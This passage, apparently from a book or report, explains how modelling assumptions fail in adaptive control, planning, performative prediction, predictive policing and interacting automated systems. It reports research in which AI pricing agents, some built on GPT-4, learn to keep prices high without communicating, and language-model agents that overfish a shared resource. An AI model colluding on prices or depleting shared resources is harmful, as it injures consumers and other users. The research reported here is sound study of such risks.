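### What the control theorists did about it

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded in an earlier report with the same title that these controllers were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The published paper has a milder conclusion, that the controllers may be used where a known stable backup controller can take over.

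In a commentary printed by the journal, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in the field, wrote that Rohrs and colleagues had missed part of the problem. He thought the trouble starts because a constant command provides enough information to determine only one setting, while the controller is adjusting two. The settings can then drift along the line of pairs that fit. A sufficiently strong and slow sine wave in the command would determine both. If the command can't be chosen, the controller can monitor how informative its signals are and, when they aren't informative enough, add a test signal or stop adapting. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accept that informative commands help, but warn that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

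According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), later work mostly followed one of two strategies, relying on informative commands or modifying the update rule. One modification adds a term that constantly pulls the settings back towards zero. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) gives an example on a different plant, where the controller's internal estimates grow without bound under a persistent disturbance without this term. But *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that a controller with such a term no longer learns the plant's true parameters, and that the remaining error depends on those unknown parameters. Another modification is a dead zone, in which the controller ignores errors below a chosen size.

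A third modification, projection, keeps the settings within fixed limits. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) describe most of the answers from the 1980s and 1990s as qualitative or valid only near a particular operating state. They prove that with projection all signals stay bounded, whatever the command, for simple plants with a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the one in the counterexample. This solves the problem Rohrs and colleagues posed, but it replaces a demanding assumption with a weaker one, because engineers still have to know that the omitted dynamics belong to that class.

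### Why planning magnifies omissions

Many AI systems choose actions by predicting the result of each available plan and picking the plan with the best prediction. This favours plans that the model overrates. If every plan is worth 10, and the model's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, the best-looking of ten plans will appear to be worth about 14.6 on average, the best-looking of 100 about 17.5, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 21.6. Real plans differ in value, so a wider search also finds better ones, but the gap between predicted and actual value tends to grow as the search widens.

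Random errors at least go both ways. If the model lacks a variable altogether, the planner gives no weight to any effect on it, and will accept any amount of damage there for the smallest gain in something the model does include. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when an agent operates in the open world. One of their examples is a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians. We can put numbers on it by assuming that people would accept two minutes of extra travel to avoid each splashing:

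| Plan | Travel time | Pedestrians splashed | Time plus two minutes per splashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside road at full speed | 20 minutes | 6 | 32 minutes |
| Riverside road, slowing for puddles | 21.5 minutes | 1 | 23.5 minutes |
| Main road | 24 minutes | 0 | 24 minutes |

A planner that minimises travel time chooses the option in the first row, which is the worst once we count the splashing. Its predictions of travel time may all be perfect, so comparing them with the actual times would not reveal the problem.

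Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish side effects from badly chosen objectives. Some self-driving cars in Boston stopped because seagulls stood in the road and would not move. Everybody wanted the rule against hitting obstacles, but the software lacked the information that a car can edge forward and startle the birds, which its developers later added. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. The manufacturer had evidently not accounted for people sleeping on the floor, and the problem came to light only after the product went on sale in Asia.

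A robot may also sense a side effect without recognising it as one. For example, it may register the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore propose collecting feedback from people, learning a penalty from it, and letting the agent give up a limited amount of performance, called slack, to reduce the penalty. With one minute of slack, the car in the table would still splash six people. With two minutes it would slow down for the puddles, and with four it would take the main road.

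The method gives priority to the assigned task, so the paper does not recommend it where side effects threaten safety. The method also depends on somebody noticing the damage and reporting it. Feedback can take a lot of effort to collect, arrive late or be biased, and a pedestrian who gets wet has no obvious way to give any.

### Learned world models and simulators

Engineers used to write such models by hand, but a growing number of systems learn them. A world model in this sense predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. A robot can use it to compare plans, or train on experience that the model generates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works on the safety of these models and names the same two dangers: errors accumulate over a long imagined sequence, and optimisation favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.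 If a model overstates a quantity by 2% at each step, and each prediction feeds into the next, it overstates that quantity by a factor of 2.7 after 50 steps.

What a learned model leaves out depends on what developers trained it to predict. Some models learn only what they need to estimate rewards, so a planner using one may be unable to distinguish two situations with the same expected reward, even if one contains a hazard. In models that generate video, a realistic picture can hide wrong physics. Models that represent objects and the space they occupy make distances explicit, but they can miss objects that are rare or hidden behind others. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle it can no longer see and plans a path through it.

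Simulators raise the same question when developers train or test a robot in software before using it in a building. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that designers build simulators too, so simulators also differ from the real environment. If the simulated floor has no loose rugs, a robot can practise for simulated years without learning about them. A test in the same simulator will not reveal the gap. Wang and colleagues hold that a test inside a world model is good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions of use. The RoboHarness success rates also come from simulation, so they would carry over to real objects only to the extent that the simulated objects behave like real ones.

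Learned simulators are in one respect harder to judge than older physics simulators, whose builders can state the conditions under which the equations hold. The validity of a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises, and neither comes with a comparable list of conditions.

### Keeping the best approximation

Researchers disagree about how to reason when no hypothesis is true. The most common answer is to carry on with the best approximation, and Jewson presents a justification for it that does not require a true model. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

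E_q[−log p(y; θ)] + KL(q, prior)

The first term is small if q favours hypotheses that give the observed data a high probability, and the second is small if q stays close to the prior. Someone who accepts this way of balancing the two can use the posterior without believing that any of the hypotheses is true.

A few strange data points can dominate the choice of "best" hypothesis, because the logarithm in the first term penalises a hypothesis without limit as the probability it gave to an observed event approaches zero. Suppose a thermometer gives 99 readings of 10 degrees and one faulty reading of 1,000. A model that assumes normally distributed errors of a fixed size will estimate the temperature at about 19.9 degrees.

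Jewson describes many replacements for the logarithm that limit such penalties. But when the model is misspecified, different replacements give different parameter values from the same data. The user therefore has to decide what the approximation is for, and a system that will have many uses may not have one best approximation. A more flexible model would also help, though Jewson warns that even some very complex models can be misspecified.

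### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

A more cautious approach is to reason with a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. The reasoner judges each action by its lowest expected value over the set. Engineers apply a similar principle in robust optimisation.

For the coin, the set could contain every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.8. The lowest probability of tails would then be 0.2, so the program would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. It would refuse the ticket at 65 cents, the price at which the Bayesian program lost 15 cents per toss, but it would also refuse it at 45 cents, which would earn five cents per toss. With a wide enough set, a cautious reasoner may find hardly any action acceptable, and a narrow set may not contain the truth. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, its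 true probability would be outside the set from 0.3 to 0.8, and the ticket would be worth 10 cents on average instead of the guaranteed minimum of 20.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study how a learner could find the right set from experience. In their game, the learner repeatedly chooses an action. Each hypothesis says only which distributions of outcomes are possible for each action, and an adversary picks one of them every time. If V* is the best value that the true hypothesis guarantees per round, the learner's regret after T rounds is

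R_T = T V* − (expected total reward)

The learner only has to do as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. It doesn't have to match the best action in hindsight, because the adversary could make that impossible. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient method whose total shortfall, or regret, over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

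The learner still needs one of its partial hypotheses to be true. This is a much weaker requirement than before, since "the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.8" can be true when the chance is neither exactly 0.3 nor exactly 0.8. However, learning with partial hypotheses can be hard to compute. The efficient method covers a special case with linear constraints, and the paper shows that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve all instances in a reasonable time.

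### Agents inside the world they model

Kosoy's work belongs to agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical descriptions of ideal reasoning by AI systems. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also in this field, use "embedded agency" to describe an agent's being part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent cannot hold a complete description of the world, because the world contains the agent itself along with everything else. On this view, realizability fails for any agent in the real world, and better data or larger models cannot fix this.

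This assumption is harder to satisfy when the environment contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not be in H. For example, if H contains only strategies that depend on the last three moves, Bob may need to remember more moves to work out which strategy Alice is using, and his own strategy is then one she has not considered. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that contains its own learners, and it remains open in general.

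Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and collaborators have developed since 2020, is an attempt to reason well without realizability. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain it as a combination of ordinary probability, where there are grounds for a number, and worst-case reasoning, where there are none. It adds to credal sets a special way of learning from observations. Each element of the set is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a plan with return f at

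λ E_μ[f] + b

The agent judges the plan by the lowest such value in its set.

The offset keeps the agent's judgements consistent over time. Suppose a plan earns 10 if a coin lands heads and x if it lands tails. Before the toss, the plan is worth 3 + 0.7x under the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.3, and 8 + 0.2x under the hypothesis that it is 0.8. If the coin lands tails, ordinary updating discards the heads branch, but the infra-Bayesian update keeps that branch's contributions, 3 and 8, as offsets. The two values therefore stay the same, apart from a common rescaling. Seeing the result doesn't change which hypothesis is the worst case for a given plan, so the agent has no reason to abandon a plan it chose beforehand.

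Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind for reinforcement learning. In an environment where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. This is encouraging, but an agent designed to guard against the worst case should do well on a worst-case measure. We can't tell from this result how much average performance the agent loses by being cautious.

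The agent also handles only stateless problems with a finite number of outcomes, in which an action does not change the situation for the next choice. Adaptive controllers and robots face infinitely many possible outcomes, and their actions affect the choices that follow. The controller in the counterexample failed because each adjustment became the starting point for the next one.

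## Assuming that the world does not react to the prediction

An adaptive controller deliberately changes the process it models. A system that only makes predictions can also change the outcomes it predicts, because people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Weather forecasts mostly avoid this problem, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

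Developers who train a model on past data usually assume that the distribution of cases does not depend on which model people use. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome. Such a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts, like the bank's, or prevent it. A prediction can also change which outcomes people record without changing the outcomes themselves.

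### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution of ordinary learning theory with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. There are then two ways for a model to be best. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that it induces:

θ_S = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_S)} L(z; θ)

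It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss once we count its own effect on the data:

θ_O = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ)} L(z; θ)

The first formula compares models on the same fixed data, whereas the second evaluates each model on the data that it would itself produce.

A stable prediction may not be the one with the lowest error, as a version of the paper's biased-coin example shows. Suppose that when a bank predicts a chance of default f for a group of risky borrowers, their actual chance of default is 0.6 + 0.2f. A prediction of 0.75 is stable, because 75% of them then default. But a prediction of 0.83 has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though only about 77% then default. The exaggerated prediction reduces the bank's error by causing more defaults, which moves the default rate further from 50% and makes outcomes easier to predict.

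Developers commonly respond to changing data by retraining the model on recent cases. Suppose outcomes average 10 plus half the last prediction, and each new model predicts the average of the latest outcomes. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and the predictions approach 20, which matches the average outcome. If the factor is 1.2 instead of one half, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and grow without limit. A stable prediction still exists at −50, but retraining moves away from it.

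The general condition for repeated retraining to converge is

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss function is γ, and β limits how sharply its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error on a single number, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is below one. Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples in which retraining never settles because one of the theorem's conditions fails.

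The theorem also assumes that a given model always induces the same data, whatever models came before it. But a borrower who defaulted under the old model is still affected by that default under the new one. Even when retraining converges, the result may be undesirable. In the example with a factor of one half, outcomes average 10 when the prediction is zero and 20 at the stable point. If these outcomes are defaults per thousand loans, the final model is correct on average but has doubled the number of defaults.

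### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can harm patients and still look accurate, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most. We can put numbers on this by supposing that there are 100 patients of each kind:

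| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found the same pattern without assuming extreme treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. They deliberately used a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature, a past policy of treating either everyone or no one, and no patient data. They therefore proved that such models are possible but didn't estimate how many hospitals have one.

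The AUC can rise or fall when a policy helps patients. If the centre had previously treated nobody, the new policy would have raised the AUC by helping the patients with slow-growing tumours. The AUC can fall when doctors successfully treat high-risk patients, because those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. To interpret a change in the AUC, a hospital has to know whom it treated before and which outcome it wants.

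Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, is more revealing. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, which was correct until the centre stopped treating them. A calibration check would find that only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has had no useful effect. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

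But retraining the model on the centre's new records, the usual repair for poor calibration, would hide the harm. The model would then predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and be calibrated again, while the centre continued to withhold the treatment. Perdomo and colleagues would call the retrained model stable.

Doctors can make self-fulfilling predictions without any software. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) considers a coma patient who dies because doctors predicted a poor outcome and withdrew life support. If the prediction was wrong, the death conceals the error. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that doctors also learn less when the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. A patient who would have died anyway still dies from the withdrawal, so the death doesn't test the prediction.

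A fixed rule can prolong this problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10% from ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose it excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants. ECMO may later improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital's records will not show this because none of them receive it.

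### Predictions that make themselves false

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service that can make its own prediction false by sending so many drivers along the fastest route that it becomes congested. In an extreme case, drivers fill a side street whenever the service predicts it will be empty and avoid it whenever the service predicts it will be full. Each retraining then reverses the previous prediction, and no stable model exists. With several services, each would also respond to the traffic that the others direct. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) describes a similar problem in forecasting political violence, since rebels may move to avoid detection once governments act on a forecast.

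In medicine, the aim is often to prevent the predicted outcome. A model that predicts HIV infection is useful because doctors can give a preventive drug to the people it flags. But if the drug works, those people avoid infection, and a later comparison of predictions with outcomes will count them as false alarms. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026, preprint) examines this problem.

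Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of the flagged patients would fall ill without treatment. Treatment prevents 30 of these cases, so an evaluator finds that 20% of the alerts were correct, when the proper figure is 50%. If another 20 patients fall ill without being flagged, the model's sensitivity appears to be 50% (20 out of 40) but is really 71% (50 out of 70).

Ansari and colleagues measured this distortion in simulations. In one, they took a published model based on health records and simulated doctors treating more of the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUC fell significantly, although the model's actual predictive ability had not changed. In another, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points made the measured share of correct alerts about 65% lower than the true share.

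Their correction adds the prevented cases back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + cases prevented / alerts

In the example, this is 20/100 + 30/100, which gives the correct 50%. Nobody can observe the 30 prevented cases, so evaluators have to estimate them from the effect of the treatment. That estimate requires data on everything that influenced both who got treated and who fell ill, and no test can confirm that the data are complete.

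A hospital that mistakes success for failure might retire a good model or retrain it. In the example, a retrained model would put the flagged patients' risk at 20%. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it would stop treating this group, and their actual risk would return to 50%. The next retraining would bring back the alerts, and the hospital would alternate between treating and not treating the same kind of patient, like the drivers on the side street.

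Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful use of a model could partly explain disappointing results such as those from the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, but the AUC alone can't distinguish this effect from the effect of differing definitions of sepsis.

### Data gathered only where the model looks

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will occur, and they send patrols to those places. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software learns from the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple model of this process, with two areas whose true crime rates never change. Each day one officer visits one of the areas, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes recorded in each so far, and records any crime found there.

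An area with more recorded crime gets more visits, and more visits produce more records. If the areas have equal crime rates, each area's share of the officer's visits settles at a random value that depends on the initial records. When each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely, so the records may never show that the areas are alike. If visits find a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets almost all the visits.

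The loop can take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, we calculate that the busier area's share of visits would not reach 90% until the record contained over a trillion crimes. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using estimated drug-crime rates for two areas of Oakland, California, and gradually discarded old records. One area had 57% of the crime, but the simulation ended up sending all patrols there.

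Counting crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because reports also come from areas without patrols. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the patrols instead of 57%. This error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crimes at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct for the patrols. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations this led to roughly the right allocation, but it might not if officers were more likely to notice crimes in some areas than in others.

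The Oakland data come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Police records of drug crime were concentrated in a few areas with largely non-white and low-income populations, but Lum and Isaac estimated from a national health survey that drug use was spread much more evenly. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the police records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

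No real patrols followed these predictions, so Lum and Isaac simulated the feedback. They added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm would have sent patrols and used the enlarged records for the next forecasts. The forecasts increasingly indicated that most crime occurred in those places. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase, so the simulation shows its consequences but provides no evidence that patrols cause such an increase.

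Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback loop does not depend on the type of crime or the estimates of drug use. Lum is right, but the reply doesn't provide the missing field data. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, reported that few independent empirical reviews existed because vendors had not released their raw data.

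Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note. Recorded crime could then rise in an area while actual crime fell, and the software would learn the opposite of what had happened.

Employers learn how well people perform only by hiring them, and banks learn whether people repay only by lending to them. If a bank's model wrongly rejects everyone from a certain district, the bank never gets the repayment data needed to correct the model. It could lend to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, but it would lose money on those who default.

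### Measuring the effect

Many predictions influence their outcomes too little to matter. A prediction that nobody acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Weak effects also tend to do little damage. If outcomes average 10 plus one-twentieth of the last prediction, repeated retraining settles on a prediction of about 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable loss functions, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to the sensitivity ε.

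But the strength of the effect can change while the software stays the same. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out that a traffic service with millions of users can shape traffic significantly, while a new competitor with fewer users has less influence. A developer who tests an app on a thousand drivers may rightly conclude that its predictions don't affect traffic, but this may stop being true as more drivers use the app.

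To measure the effect, it is not enough to compare people who received high and low predictions, because they differed beforehand. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random while collecting the training data, before anyone builds a model. If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, they estimate that the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

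N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²)

where s = α₀ + α₁ and d = α₀ − α₁. To detect a difference between 10% and 20%, each group needs about 98 cases. For a difference between 10% and 11%, it needs about 7,200. Even then the test would miss a real difference about half the time, because N is the size at which the expected difference only just reaches significance. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many cases.

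The method assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, so a prediction that helped some people and harmed others could show no effect on average. It would also be hard to justify giving patients random predictions about whether they will survive.

Such experiments are easier to run on websites. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results and recorded what they clicked. They used tens of thousands of clicks to measure how far a search engine can steer traffic by reordering its results. Unlike the policing simulations, this is direct field evidence, but it covers only the immediate effect on clicks, not what happens when a search engine retrains on them.

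Hospitals can begin with a silent test, in which the model runs but nobody acts on its predictions. In *From prediction to practice*, a model that predicts missed scan appointments had an AUC of 0.65 in validation and 0.61 during a 13-month silent test. The predictions could not have caused that fall, which the paper attributes partly to changes in the kinds of appointment. A silent test also provides a baseline for judging what happens after staff start using the model.

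Without such a comparison, a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. *Validation is not enough* reports that one deployed clinical system's AUC fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.78 after its first six months of use, and another's from 0.80 to 0.75. Their calibration figures suggest that both were by then predicting more events than occurred. Staff may have been preventing some of the predicted events, or the patients may have changed for unrelated reasons.

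According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Comparing their patients' outcomes shows whether the model helps, even if its measured accuracy falls. After the trial, a hospital could keep withholding predictions for a few randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this may put those patients at risk once the model has become part of standard care. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a more general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A hospital that gives every doctor the predictions may help the most patients, but it then has no current patients treated without the predictions to compare them with.

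## Assuming that other automated systems are absent, passive or independent

Software, as well as people, can react to a prediction or a price. It now makes many of the decisions in shops, markets and traffic, often faster than a person could follow and by rules that outsiders can't read. Developers can treat this other software as absent by leaving it out of their model. They can also include it but treat it as passive, assuming that it will carry on as before whatever the new system does. Developers who rely on several systems can treat them as independent, assuming that a failure in one is no evidence of whether the others will fail.

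### Two booksellers

In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost over $1.7 million each. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out why by watching the prices change. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

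0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price that rises about 27% a round grows a millionfold in about 58 rounds. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If nobody had changed the rules, the higher price would have returned to its peak after about 51 more rounds, or seven weeks.

Each rule makes some sense alone. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He guessed that bordeebook, which had far more customer reviews, didn't have a copy and planned to buy profnath's if anybody ordered, so it had to charge more. Both rules use the other seller's price as evidence of what the book is worth, but that price stops being evidence once a program calculates it from one's own. Any two such rules drive prices up without limit if their factors multiply to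 more than one, and down towards zero if they multiply to less. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, their prices would have halved about every 204 rounds.

Neither program learned anything or contained a complicated model, so this kind of failure doesn't require AI. A maximum price would have stopped it.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply within a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within a quarter of an hour. A joint investigation by the SEC, which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, traced the fall to the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the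 price.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. Bad news about European debt has already made the market turbulent. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The fund, high-frequency traders and others sell, and the futures fall by about 3%. Arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell shares, which carries the fall into the stock market. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings. |
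| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices then begin to recover. |
| 3:00 | The futures are about 5% below the previous day's close, after a low of about 9% below. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the investigators described these firms as passing the same positions rapidly back and forth like a "hot potato". Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, points out that this burst of trading made the fund's program sell faster, because the program sold a fixed 9% of the volume. At that rate, 27,000 contracts of trading required it to sell about 2,400 more, although the firms behind that trading had absorbed only 200.

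The program used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. That works when investors are buying to hold, but it fails when much of the volume comes from machines reselling to each other. In the stock market, over 20,000 trades were made at prices more than 60% away from their levels moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000, according to the SEC.

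People still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's order made up less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out, and that the market had already been falling. Kyle holds that high-frequency traders at first softened the fall by buying, then worsened it by selling what they had bought. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but it is unclear how much his orders contributed. The interaction seems better established than any single cause, since neither a large sale nor fast trading usually produces such a fall.

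### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Interacting programs can also produce a stable result that harms everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms whose pricing programs learn by trial and error. Each program keeps a table Q of how profitable each price has proved, given the prices in the previous round, and updates it by the rule

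Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the previous set of prices, a is the price the program chose, and π is the profit it made. The last term is the best value in the table for the new situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the table, and δ discounts later profits.

The standard proof that this method finds the best policy assumes that the environment responds to each action with fixed probabilities. A rival that is also learning breaks that assumption, so the proof gives no indication of where the two will end up. In the simulations they mostly ended up with high prices. The usual measure of this is

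profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which ranged from about 70% to 90%. If competition would earn a firm 10 and a shared monopoly 20, the firms earned between 17 and 19.

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to collude. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices. A price cut therefore brought little lasting gain. A firm that had tested its program only against a rival with fixed prices would have missed this behaviour.

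The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a simple, unchanging market, which real firms don't have. Language models seem to need much less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. There is also some field evidence from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from price movements which stations used the software, so this evidence is less direct than the simulations.

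*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among interacting AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. Conflict includes cases in which each agent gains by using up a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested this with language-model agents that fished from a shared lake. Most of the models overfished until the stock collapsed, but they did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Newer models may not need the prompt, but the experiment is still a reason to test agents in groups, because an agent that manages a resource well alone may deplete it when others use it too.

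### Copies that fail together

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup persistently faced a different way from the tow truck.

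If one human driver in 1,000 would have hit the pickup, and drivers make such mistakes independently, the chance that two given drivers both hit it is one in a million. In practice the chance is higher, because what confuses one person about a truck may confuse another. But two cars with the same software are closer to one driver who meets the truck twice, so if the software caused the first car's mistake, the second car is likely to repeat it.

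Sharing software also makes repairs quicker. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and finished by 12 January, whereas nobody can correct a misconception in every human driver within a month. Newsday reported that the recall potentially covered 444 vehicles. Those cars all had the same defect until they were updated, so a larger fleet would have given it more chances to cause a collision.

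Identical copies of a system also have trouble settling who goes first. If two automated cars arrive at a junction together, each programmed to wait three seconds and go if the other has not moved, both will set off after three seconds, brake, and start waiting again. People get out of this because one is usually quicker or waves the other through. Software can use a random delay instead, but only if its developers expected the car to meet another like itself.

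### What correlation does to a backup

Engineers often add a second check in case the first one fails. If each of two checks misses 1% of dangerous cases and they fail independently, they both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one case in 10,000. If the second check misses every case that the first one misses, they both miss one in 100, and the second check is useless. In general, when each check misses a share p and their failures have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

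p² + ρ p(1 − p)

| Correlation | Both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

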